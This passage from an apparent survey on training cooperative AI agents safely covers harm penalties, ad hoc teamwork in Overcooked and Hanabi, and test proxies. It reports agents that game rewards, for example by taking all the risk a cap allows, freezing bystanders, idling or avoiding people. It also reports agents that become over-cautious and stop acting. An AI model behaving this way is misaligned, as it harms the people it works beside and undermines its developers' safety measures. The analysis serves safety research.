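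In the earlier example, the search robot's shortcut knocks the firefighter down one time in ten and raises the robot's expected score as long as the penalty for a knockdown is below 80 points. Suppose every mission offers this shortcut once, the cap is 0.02 knockdowns per mission, η is 500, and the robot fully adapts to the penalty in each round.

| Round | Price of a knockdown (λ) | What the robot learns | Knockdowns per mission | Change in λ |
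|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | Take the shortcut | 0.10 | +40 |
| 2 | 115 | Wait for her | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | 105 | Wait for her | 0 | −10 |
| 4 | 95 | Wait for her | 0 | −10 |
| 5 | 85 | Wait for her | 0 | −10 |

The penalty then returns to 75 and the cycle repeats. The knockdown rate averages exactly 0.02 over the five rounds, as required. But a developer who stopped after round 1 would release a robot that knocks someone down in one mission out of ten, five times the cap. Real training changes the policy more gradually, which makes these swings smaller but doesn't always remove them. Chance also adds to the swings. If the true rate is 0.02, a batch of 100 missions will contain no knockdowns 13 percent of the time, and the penalty will fall even though the true rate is still at the cap.

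The best policy under this cap takes the shortcut in one mission out of five and waits for the firefighter in the rest, since that earns the most points while keeping the average at 0.02. The program therefore scores highest by taking all the risk the cap allows. Setting d to zero removes that allowance, but where every movement carries some small risk, only a robot that stands still can meet the cap.

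The self-adjusting penalty, λ, has one advantage under time pressure, which is that it rises automatically during training if haste leads to more harm than the cap allows. In the firing example, subtracting 2 from the reward for waiting meant that the penalty had to rise from 9 to 29 to keep the agent equally careful. With λ, nobody has to calculate that increase. However, λ adjusts only to the haste in the simulator and stays fixed after training, so a team that faces tighter deadlines than the simulated ones gets no extra protection.

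**A cap on average harm can still allow frequent harm in some conditions.** Suppose 50 of 1,000 missions take place in heavy smoke. A robot that never knocks anyone down in clear air, but does so in 40 percent of the smoky missions, causes 20 knockdowns and meets the cap. Yet a crew that always gets the smoky missions faces a 40 percent risk each time. A separate cap for smoky missions would help if the designers thought of smoke. Protecting people in each individual case requires a limit that applies at every moment, such as a safety filter.

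### Rewards that count obstruction

A robot that blocks a corridor injures nobody, so neither a penalty nor a cap on injuries would discourage it. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed adding other agents' expected rewards to the learning agent's own, multiplied by a weight that they call a caring coefficient. When the agents act at the same time and there is one partner, the reward is

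own reward + α × partner's expected reward

The test used a small grid world where two simulated agents each had to build a box in a factory with one key. The partner followed fixed rules and lost 100 points if it could never get into the factory.

| Weight on the partner (α) | What the learning agent does | Its reward | Partner's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
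| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on the way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the partner use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The rewards determine the values of the weight α at which the learning agent's behavior changes. Returning the key loses the agent 1 point and spares its partner a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile once α exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the partner go first loses the agent 8 points and spares the partner a loss of 8, so it is worthwhile only when α exceeds 1. A tiny weight was enough to remove the serious obstruction, while a large one only shifted the 8-point loss from the partner to the agent.

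I find this encouraging because, as with the key, a lot of obstruction in real teams probably hinders the person badly but would take the machine almost no effort to avoid. For example, a search robot may lose only a second by scanning a room from beside the doorway instead of in it.

The weight can also be too high. In another example, one agent owned a garden on the shortest route to an exit. The learning agent walked through the garden when it placed no weight on the owner, and walked around it when the weight was 1. When the weight was 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer route too.

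Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried different ways of combining the interests of several others. When the reward was based on their average, the learning agent left a shared toy near most of them. When it was based on the worst-off, the agent minimised the toy's distance to the furthest one. A third version subtracted points for leaving others worse off than at the start but gave none for helping them, so the agent left the toy where it was, because moving it would have harmed one of the others. The worst-off version has some appeal for a rescue team, since the person furthest from the exit is often the one in most danger.

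All these rewards depend on an estimate of what the other agents want. The researchers supplied this estimate in their grid worlds and acknowledge they have no realistic way to obtain it elsewhere. A firefighter's priorities can change within seconds, for example when she hears a child.

### Keeping a person's options open

Empowerment avoids the need to know what a person wants. It measures how much the person's actions affect what happens next, so an agent that preserves it should leave the person able to pursue whatever goal she has. In the version that recent work uses, it is the mutual information between the person's next few actions and the situation that follows them:

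E = I(actions; situation after H steps)

Empowerment is measured in bits. If a firefighter is equally likely to choose any of eight moves, and each takes her to a different place, her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the robot stops across the corridor and leaves her only two places to go, her empowerment falls to 1 bit.

A designer can add β points per bit per second to the robot's reward. Blocking the corridor for 20 seconds then reduces the reward by 2 × 20 × β = 40β points. If the scan is worth 10 points, the robot earns more by moving aside whenever β is above 0.25.

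Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work in which assistants that tried to increase a person's empowerment sometimes did better than assistants that tried to guess the person's goal. But empowerment counts a person's options regardless of their value. If the firefighter can reach four places, including the exit, she has 2 bits of empowerment. If she can reach eight storage cupboards instead, she has 3, so a robot trained on empowerment alone would favor the cupboards. Calculating empowerment further into the future would help, since a person who gets outside can go almost anywhere, but it takes much more computation.

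A further problem is that helping one person can disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one simulated user while a simulated bystander pursued goals of its own. All three shared a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others to infer the user's goal and serve it. The bystander counted as disempowered if it had less control than it would have had with an assistant that acted at random. For each type of assistant, the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which this happened.

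| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants had a reason to hurt the bystander, but their reward did not include the bystander's interests. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

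Yang and colleagues suggest that the striking 96 percent figure arose because an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The empowerment calculation already modelled the bystander as moving at random, so an assistant using it had less to gain from freezing the bystander. If that explanation is right, the difference came from a modelling assumption that a designer could easily have changed, and it would be rash to conclude that empowerment is generally the safer objective.

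These percentages also measure only how often the bystander lost some control, so a small loss counts as much as being frozen. An assistant that acts at random is an odd baseline, since it will sometimes clear the bystander's path by accident. I would have liked a comparison with an assistant that stays still.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on another 110 layouts. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. With the joint reward, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user's own reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues weighted both people equally and note that there is no correct answer to whose options should count for more.

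In a mixed team, everyone within the robot's reach is a teammate, so a reward that counts only the person the robot is assigned to is wrong. Deciding how much weight to give each teammate is harder. Equal weights would be a mistake when one firefighter is carrying a casualty and another is checking an empty room, and the robot may not know who is doing which. We also don't know how real teammates would respond, because the people in these experiments were programs with fixed behaviour. Real teammates might shout at the robot or learn to walk around it.

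### Signs that training has gone wrong

Every method in this section can reduce recorded harm by making the agent useless, so developers should look at harm and completed work together and be suspicious when both fall.

Over-caution showed up as extra draws in the dogfights, and it can also appear suddenly as the penalty rises. Suppose an agent's sensors never make it more than 95 percent sure that a target is hostile. With g = 1 and no deduction for waiting, a penalty of 18 gives a firing threshold of 0.947, so the agent still fires in the clearest cases. A penalty of 20 raises the threshold to 0.952, and the agent never fires. A developer who raises the penalty in large steps could therefore skip the useful range. Better sensors would raise the 95 percent limit, which doesn't depend on the penalty.

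Idleness can be harder to see, because a capable partner keeps the team's score up. One test is to replace the agent with one that does nothing. If the score barely changes, the agent was contributing very little. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out a related problem with some of their rewards, which penalize the agent for its effect on others only when it finishes its task. The agent can put off the penalty by never finishing. They prove that this cannot happen if the agent loses points at every step, later rewards count in full and the task can always be finished. Under those conditions, a small time penalty makes the agent more considerate, although in the firing example it made the agent more dangerous.

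An agent can also avoid harming a person by staying away from her. Rewarding it directly for distance is especially risky. When Selmonaj and colleagues trained aircraft to escape from enemies, they tried adding 0.1 points for every step spent more than 13 kilometres away. Twenty such steps offset the penalty for being shot down, and the agents survived for less time than those that received only penalties. When the reward also depended on speed, they flew out of the permitted area more often. A search robot rewarded for keeping its distance from firefighters might likewise stay away from them instead of searching.

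Avoidance also distorts the safety figures. In this invented example, a developer retrains the robot with a larger penalty:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 4 | 1 |
| Minutes within 3 metres of a person | 200 | 20 |
| Near misses per 100 minutes at close range | 2 | 5 |

The total has fallen by three quarters, but each minute spent beside this robot now appears more dangerous than before, though with so few events it is hard to be sure. The robot has had little practice at working close to people, and a fire will eventually force it into the same corridor as a person. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents can similarly learn to work around the person instead of with them. Developers can look for this behaviour by recording how long the agent spends near its partner, and by including training tasks that the two can only finish side by side.

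## Preparing the agent for people it has never worked with

A penalty for harming partners shapes the agent's behavior only around the partners it trained with. At a real fire, the search robot may work with a crew from the next town, whose members turn, wait and hurry differently from any partner in its simulator.

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) made this problem a formal challenge for AI research in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*. In their opening example, a cyclist falls in a park and is badly hurt, and several strangers run to help. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the victim's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language. These strangers have to work as an ad hoc team. Stone and colleagues asked for an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates"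 on tasks to which everyone can contribute.

They also proposed a test for comparing agents. The tester removes a random member from a team that can do the task, puts the agent in the empty place and records the team's score. The agent with the highest total over many teams and tasks counts as the best ad hoc teammate. Their example scores include time to reach the goal and goals scored, but not injuries, and most later work also leaves injuries out.

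*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) defines the problem by three assumptions. The agent and its teammates have had no chance to agree on roles or train together. The agent can influence its teammates but cannot change how they make decisions. Everyone shares a goal, though individuals may also have their own goals that don't conflict with it. For example, a firefighter may want to find the guests and also get home alive.

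Zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating without any practice together, is a special case in which every teammate's behaviour comes from the same reward. Researchers usually test it by pairing agents from separate training runs. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for partners that learned by the same method from different random starting points, and "ad hoc teamwork" for partners that learned by different methods. Other researchers treat the two terms as synonyms. The distinction matters for safety because a firefighter's behaviour doesn't come from a reward that a designer wrote, so a good zero-shot score with other agents is only weak evidence of how an agent will treat her.

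A briefing can sometimes remove the problem. If the fire service tells every crew that the robot keeps to the left wall, nobody has to guess where it will go. Ad hoc teamwork is for people who missed the briefing, such as hotel guests and crews called in from elsewhere, and for situations the briefing didn't cover.

### How self-play produces private conventions

The search robot's habit of passing its own copy on the left can begin by chance. Suppose two copies earn 1 point if both go left or both go right, and lose 1 if they collide. Early in training, they might choose left 51 percent of the time. Going left then earns 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 points on average and going right loses 0.02, so training makes left a little more common, which raises the average score for going left further. Once the habit is fixed, a firefighter who picks a side at random will collide with a copy half the time.

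Self-play does not correct this. Jha and colleagues explain that once two copies of the agent have found a solution that works, neither gains by trying another one alone. In a competitive game, however, an opponent keeps looking for weaknesses, which forces the agent to deal with new situations.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of why a partner's mistakes are worse than an opponent's. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best move and expects 3 points, but gets 7 if the opponent plays badly. In the cooperative version, the agent tries for 8 points, which depends on the partner's best move. If the partner plays badly, both get 1 point, the worst result in the game.

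Carroll and colleagues also adapted the video game *Overcooked* for research, and most of the studies below use a version of it. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it to a counter for 20 points. One kitchen is a ring around a central counter, where the cooks can both walk clockwise or both anticlockwise. Agents trained by self-play usually expected one direction for any given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents often collided with them, and kept colliding until the person gave way.

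In a hotel where the corridor forms a ring around the lifts, a robot that usually travels clockwise could meet a firefighter heading anticlockwise for the stairs. A safety filter would stop the robot before it hit her, but the robot would still block her way. If the nearest place to let it pass is 12 metres behind her, walking there and back at 1.2 metres per second takes her 20 seconds.

### Working out what kind of partner this is

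The agent can identify its partner's habits as they work together. In type-based methods, which Mirsky and colleagues describe as common in this field, the designer gives the agent a set of possible partner types, each with its own rule for choosing actions. After each move it observes, the agent updates the probability of each type, usually with Bayes' rule.

Take a robot and a firefighter approaching a narrow doorway from opposite sides. The designer has included two types: partners who wait at doorways and partners who rush through them. In any half second, a rusher steps forward with probability 0.8 and a waiter with probability 0.2, so a forward step is four times likelier from a rusher. The robot starts with even odds. After one forward step, the probability that she is a rusher is

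0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80 percent

Each further step multiplies the odds by four, so the probability reaches 94 percent after two steps and 98.5 percent after three. It passes 99 percent after four steps, or two seconds.

The robot may have less than two seconds to decide. If she will reach the doorway in 1.2 seconds and the robot needs 0.5 seconds to stop, it must decide within 0.7 seconds. By then it has seen only one move. Its estimate is 80 percent if she stepped forward and 20 percent if she stood still, and neither is certain enough to rely on when her safety is at stake.

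The agent may not need to know its teammate's type if one action is acceptable for both types. The table gives invented figures for the seconds lost, with a collision counted as 100 seconds.

| Robot's action | Cost if she waits | Cost if she rushes | Average cost at 20% rusher | Average cost at 80% rusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through | 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Stop in the doorway | 5 | 20 | 8 | 17 |
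| Pull in beside the doorway | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Pulling in beside the doorway has the lowest average loss at both estimates, and its worst case is only 6 seconds. Going through has a lower average loss only after she has stood still for three observations in a row, when the chance that she is a rusher has fallen to 1.5 percent. Stopping in the doorway is never the best choice, although a robot with a simple "when unsure, stop" rule might do it.

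The 6 seconds also depend on the robot eventually moving. If she and the robot always wait for each other, they will stand there until the air runs out, so the robot needs a time limit after which it backs away or signals and goes first. In a corridor with no room to pull in, there may be no safe action, so the robot must decide earlier, while it can still reverse, or stay out while people are using the corridor.

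Type-based methods work well only if the partner resembles one of the types on the robot's list. A firefighter dragging a casualty might alternate between stepping and resting, which matches none of them. The robot's estimate would then keep moving between 80 and 50 percent and never settle. The calculation also treats each step as independent evidence, so if her second step simply continues the first, the estimate of 94 percent after two steps is too high. She may also be watching the robot, and wait only because it looks as though it will not wait for her.

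### Training with varied partners

The other main approach is to train the agent with many kinds of partner. Self-play maximises the score S(agent, agent), whereas this approach maximises the average of S(agent, partner) over a population of partners, so a habit that suits only one of them scores lower.

Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in 2019. One trained by self-play, one in a small population of agents that played with one another, and one with a program that imitated recorded human players. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human imitator scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. The differences were smaller than in simulation, which the researchers suspected was because people worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them, for example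 by staying out of a corner that an agent kept using.

That adaptation can make scores misleading. When a person learns to step aside for a stubborn agent, the score goes up even though the person is still the one giving way. Even the best agent was sometimes stubborn. In the ring kitchen, it usually followed the person's choice of direction when carrying onions, but when carrying a plate to collect soup, it took the shorter route even with a person in the way. Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculation and don't count how often each behaviour occurred.

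Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) then showed, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, that an agent could learn to work with people without training on recordings of them. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. In the first, 32 agents learn separately by self-play from different random starting points, so that they settle on different conventions. The program saves an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. In the second stage, the final agent trains with all 96 versions, which no longer change, so it has to adapt to them.

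The researchers tested the agents with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games and earned 10 cents per dish. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with any other agent, including one trained with an imitation of human players. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner.

The unskilled partners were essential. In simulation, training the final agent only with fully trained partners cut its deliveries per game from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitated human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Leaving out the less skilled versions also significantly reduced deliveries with real people. This is relevant to emergencies because a disoriented person may behave more like a beginner than an expert. Adding more training partners helped only up to a point. Deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 partners to 10.6 with 32, but only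 to 10.8 with 128.

Strouse and colleagues also measured how much of each game the agents spent moving, because an agent that moves more may be colliding less. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved the most, in 35 percent of time steps. One participant said that some partners knew to move around them, while others got "stuck" until the participant moved. But the measure is indirect, because an agent can also keep moving by pacing back and forth or by taking every path before the person can.

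If every simulated partner in training learned to maximise the score, none of them will do something sensible that the score doesn't reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice. The simulated partners all cook onions, so when a person prefers to make tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the person's plan. A robot whose simulated partners only searched rooms in the most efficient order would be just as unprepared for a firefighter who turns back for a missing colleague.

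Designers can also deliberately vary the conventions in the population. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trains partners to score badly with one another and adds a term to the training objective to discourage sabotage. In a user study in the ring kitchen, where conventions clash most visibly, people scored higher with the agent trained with these partners than people did with an expert human partner.

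Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Their agent learned by self-play, each time in a new kitchen from a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ of them. A habit such as always moving clockwise is of little use in a kitchen that isn't a ring, so this training favors more general habits. In their study with people, the agent scored higher than agents trained with varied partners, and participants rated it as more cooperative.

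Varying the surroundings doesn't remove private conventions completely. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several agents this way and found that at one spot in the ring kitchen, some preferred to start clockwise and others anticlockwise. They then trained a new agent with such agents as partners, and also taught it to predict what the kitchen would look like after the next move. In a simpler game with an unfamiliar partner and unfamiliar goal positions, the new agent scored about twice as much as one trained by Jha and colleagues' method.

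Zhang and colleagues also had 73 people play with six kinds of agent in one of two kitchens. Teams scored significantly more with the new agent, even though it had never trained in either kitchen. Players also agreed less with the statement "The agent frequently got in my way" when rating the new agent than when rating the others. These ratings are direct evidence about obstruction, but they are opinions, and the researchers didn't check them against the players' recorded movements.

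The new agent predicted where people would move next more accurately than chance, and its accuracy was higher in games with higher scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict. If so, prediction will be least reliable around people who are confused or struggling, who may also be the least able to get out of the way.

**Average and difficult partners.** How a training program chooses partners affects whom the agent learns to protect. Suppose Policy A scores 100 with nine types of partner and 10 with the tenth, while Policy B scores 85 with all ten. If the program chooses the types equally often, A does better, averaging 91 to B's 85. If it concentrates on the type with the lowest score, B does much better. Some methods give the agent extra practice with difficult partners. If A's low score with the tenth type reflects a robot that keeps blocking people who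 panic, B is clearly the better policy for a fire service.

### Teams of more than two

When an agent works with two people, it also has to fit in with whatever they have already worked out between themselves. *Beyond Partner Diversity* addresses this by adding two rewards to training with varied partners, a method called influence-based team steering.

The first reward encourages actions that set up a teammate's next contribution. While the simulated teams are learning, the program predicts how likely each teammate is to take the most consequential available action within the next four steps. It makes one prediction from the situation alone and a second that also accounts for the agent's action. The agent's reward is the increase from the first prediction to the second, averaged over its teammates. If putting an onion on the counter raises the predicted probability for one teammate from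 30 to 50 percent and leaves the other's unchanged, the agent earns 0.1 before weighting.

The second reward steers the team towards patterns that scored well in the past. Each team m in a pool of five simulated teams has a quality S(m) between 0 and 1, based on its task score. From the last 20 steps of play, a neural network estimates the probability p(m) that the current team is playing like team m. The quality of the current play is then

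Q = p(1)S(1) + p(2)S(2) + … + p(5)S(5)

and the agent earns a reward when Q rises over the next ten steps. Suppose only two of the teams are relevant, with qualities of 0.9 and 0.4. If the probabilities move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.6 and 0.4, Q rises from 0.55 to 0.70. The agent earns half of the increase, or 0.075.

Neither reward can fall below zero, which matters for safety. The first doesn't penalize an agent for blocking a teammate and cutting the probability of a useful action from 30 percent to 5, and the second doesn't penalize it for moving the team into a worse pattern. The agent may still earn less from the task itself, but only if the obstruction lowers the team's score. The quality S(m) also depends entirely on the task score, so if the best-scoring team in the pool scored well by squeezing past one another, the agent would learn to steer people towards doing the same. A designer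 could change both fairly easily, by letting the first reward go negative and by subtracting collisions from S(m).

Thirty people took part in the human study. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 played in pairs with an agent. Everyone tried three agents in three kitchens. The two comparison agents had trained with varied partners, one of them using the method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), which creates those partners with a generative model.

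| Setting | New method | Agent with varied partners | Agent with generated partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, Pipeline kitchen | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people, Forced Coordination kitchen | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The researchers report significant improvements in only these two of the six settings. The results show that the method can help teams with two people, which earlier *Overcooked* studies had not tested. But the game waited for every player to choose before anything moved, so nobody was under time pressure, and the players were not allowed to talk. The researchers measured scores, workload and opinions of the agent, including trust, but not collisions or blocking. In the groups of three, people still trusted their human teammate more than any of the agents.

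### When the agent works alone beside the person

An agent can also cope with unfamiliar partners by not relying on them for anything. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) found that learned agents tended to do this.

They first tested an agent published by Carroll and colleagues. In the ring kitchen, an efficient plan is to pass ingredients across the central counter. When a person put an ingredient there, the agent froze for about 80 percent of the remaining game, and the team scored 0. When the person gave up on this plan and both players carried their own ingredients clockwise, the team scored 40.

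In another kitchen, mixed soups earned more than single-ingredient ones, but players had to share ingredients to make them. Two hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408 points, while two that worked separately scored 306. A Fictitious Co-Play agent scored only 295 with its simulated partner, and people who played with it did not score much higher than the programs that worked separately.

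In Fictitious Co-Play, about a third of the agent's training partners are untrained and act at random. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the agent therefore learns to do everything itself. If they are right, the partners that made the agent robust with beginners also made it a poor collaborator with everyone else. They didn't test this explanation, for example by training an agent with fewer random partners.

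Working separately has some safety benefits. Two cooks who stay in their own halves of the kitchen rarely collide, and planners separate helicopters from drones for the same reason. It becomes dangerous when the person expects help or needs the agent to move. A robot that has learned to ignore its partner will not take the other end of a stretcher, and one that freezes when its partner does something unexpected may block the only way out.

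**Letting people reprogram the agent.** In the main experiment, 50 participants, split into five groups of ten, played four games in each of two kitchens. Four of the groups had an agent that chose each action by following a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions.

- The first group could edit the tree between games.
- In the second group, the agent retrained itself for five minutes between games, using recordings of the person's play.
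- The third group could look at the tree but not change it.
- The fourth group never saw the tree.
- The fifth group played with a Fictitious Co-Play agent, which is a neural network.

In the kitchen where collaboration was optional, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it, and their scores rose significantly over the four games. Looking at the tree without editing it gave no measurable advantage. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the players to pass things to each other, no group improved significantly. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did best overall there, though a few people who edited their agent beat the Fictitious Co-Play group's best scores in the last two games. The neural network started with an advantage, because the trees performed worse even before anyone played with them. With ten people per group, the study could easily have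 missed smaller differences.

In the kitchen where collaboration was optional, hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408 points, and no group came near that score. When designers understand a task well, a few explicit rules for working together may still be better than learning.

Participants did their editing between games, with no time limit, so the method is better suited to preparation at a fire station than to use during a fire. After a drill, for example, a crew could tell the robot to wait beside doorways. Editing also adds the risk that somebody in a hurry to improve the score could delete the rule that makes the robot wait. The safety filter and the separation distances should therefore stay outside the part that users can edit. The editing tool also needs work, as participants rated its usability at 58 on average, with wide variation.

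### What these studies recorded about harm

None of the studies with people reports a count of collisions, and they used video games, in which nobody could be injured. The table shows the result from each study that comes closest to measuring harm.

| Study | People | Main measures | Evidence about collisions or blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Score | Descriptions of repeated collisions |
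| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Dishes delivered, preferences | Share of time spent moving, participants' comments |
| Paleja and colleagues | 50 | Score, workload, ratings | Description of one agent freezing, from a trial before the experiment |
| *Beyond Partner Diversity* | 30 | Score, workload, ratings | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Score, ratings | Ratings of how often the agent got in the way |

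The game also penalises collisions very little. Two *Overcooked* players who try to enter the same square both stay where they are, according to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024). Strouse and colleagues' games ran at 300 steps a minute, so each player loses a fifth of a second, and training will favour barging through whenever it saves more time than that. A better score in such a game could mean fewer collisions, or it could mean faster cooking with just as many.

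The evidence that self-play is dangerous is stronger than the evidence that training with varied partners makes an agent safe. Self-play by its nature produces private conventions, which have appeared in several different games, and there is no reason to think a heavy robot would be free of them. It is reasonable to guess that training with varied partners would reduce injuries, but none of these studies tested this.

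Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. A game's record can show every step at which two players tried to enter the same square, how long each standoff lasted and who gave way. *Beyond Partner Diversity* comes with recordings of 90 games between two people and an agent, so researchers could start counting standoffs without recruiting anyone. Knowing who gives way would be especially useful. If a person backs off in five of ten standoffs with one agent but in all ten with another, the second agent has learned to rely on people getting out of its way.

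## Testing with scripted and simulated teammates

Before anyone shares a corridor with the search robot, its developers can run it through thousands of simulated corridors and count every collision and standoff. In those runs, the firefighter is played by a proxy, a program that takes a person's place in training or testing. The proxy may follow a fixed script, imitate recordings of people, or be a language model instructed to act like a person. The choice matters because a robot that hurts only people who panic will look safe if it is tested with proxies that never panic.

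| Test partner | Cost | Repeatability | Coverage of rare behaviour | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Some hours to write, almost nothing to run | Exact | Anything the tester thinks of | Low, because it reacts little or not at all |
| Proxy learned from human data | Many recordings and a training run, then cheap | High | Only what the recordings contain | Good for ordinary behaviour by people like those recorded |
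| Language model playing a person | A fee for every run | Moderate, because its replies vary | Anything a prompt can describe, though it may play the part too politely | Convincing wording, less convincing behaviour |
| Real people | Payment, staff time and safety precautions | Low, because people differ and learn | Only as often as it happens | Highest, if the drill resembles the job |

Scripts are the natural place to start, since a robot that runs over a scripted firefighter isn't ready to meet a real one.

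### Hand-written tests

Software engineers write unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of behaviour. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to agents that play *Overcooked*, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. They looked for unusual partner behaviour and situations that might arise, and wrote tests to check that the agent responded sensibly. The tests revealed differences between training methods that mostly didn't show up in the average score.

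An average score can hide rare failures. If a partner freezes in one game out of 100, and the agent scores 0 in that game instead of 100, its average falls by only one point.

A test for the search robot needs a starting situation, a rule for the firefighter and a condition for passing. Some invented examples:

| What the scripted firefighter does | The robot passes if |
|---|---|
| Walks ahead of the robot, then stops dead | It stops at least half a metre behind her |
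| Reaches a doorway at the same moment and keeps going | It clears the doorway within two seconds |
| Turns back to look for a colleague | It backs up far enough to let her past |
| Crawls, dragging a casualty | It never comes between the two of them and the exit |

Each script can produce many runs. With six walking speeds, ten starting distances and five sensor delays, the first script gives 300. If the robot hits her in four of them, all at the highest speed and the longest delay, its developers know to investigate that combination. They can also repeat the same 300 runs after each round of retraining to catch any faults it introduced.

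Scripted tests are limited to the situations their designers thought of. A firefighter who follows a fixed rule also doesn't jump out of the way, so a test may fail a robot that real people could easily avoid. This error is fairly harmless and arguably useful, because people shouldn't have to dodge the robot. Training the robot on the tests is a worse problem, because it may learn those 300 runs and very little else. Developers should therefore keep some scripts out of training.

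### Proxies learned from recordings

A learned proxy can show habits that no tester would think to script. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four such proxies for the card game Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and can tell one another about those cards only through a limited set of hints. The best possible score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of zero.

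The researchers started by training a neural network to imitate human players, a method called behavioural cloning. The network learned to predict a player's next move from the game's history up to that point. It was trained on 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live.

Partners trained only by imitation were fragile. Good players rarely reach the positions that follow a blunder, so an imitator has few examples to copy after it blunders. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player imitators scored zero in 11 and 18 percent of games, and the three-player imitators scored zero in 76 and 66 percent.

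The second stage therefore used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The training program minimises

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D

where L is the ordinary training loss, which pushes towards higher scores, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proxy's choices have moved from the imitator's:

D = Σ q(a) × ln(q(a)/p(a))

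Here q(a) is the probability that the imitator makes move a, and p(a) is the probability that the proxy does. Suppose that in one position the imitator discards a card 20 percent of the time and otherwise gives a hint. If retraining lowers the proxy's discard rate to 15 percent, D is 0.009. If it lowers the rate to 2 percent, D is 0.30, about 33 times as much. The penalty is therefore small when retraining slightly corrects a human habit and much larger when it removes the habit.

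After this stage, none of the proxies scored zero in more than 0.34 percent of games with copies of itself.

Dizdarević and colleagues then checked whether the proxies still played like people. On recorded games that the imitators had never seen, the two-player proxies' top-ranked move matched the human's 63 percent of the time, slightly less often than the imitators' did. This figure understates the resemblance because a position often allows several sensible moves, and the human's choice was one of the proxy's top two 82 percent of the time. In two-player games, the two proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, on 45 and 48 percent of turns when a hint was possible, compared with 47 percent for people. The proxies usually coordinated well with the original imitators, though some of those games failed completely.

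These checks show that the proxies resemble the players of hanab.live, who share a set of strategies called the H-group conventions, but they are weaker evidence about how people behave when things go wrong. The researchers released 3,079 of the games. The lowest score is 13, so none of these games ended with three mistakes, which would have scored zero. If the other games are similar, the proxies had hardly any human failures to learn from, and the second stage then trained them to fail even less. A firefighter proxy built in the same way from successful drills would almost never fail. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation, games between the proxies and people, is still to be done.

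The organizers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can tune an agent to them. Entrants register their experiment in advance and get one set of 1,000 games. The table gives the first results for two players.

| Agent | Trained on the released human games? | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | No | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained to partner an imitator | Yes | 19.41 | 20 |
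| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | No | 10.16 | 14 |
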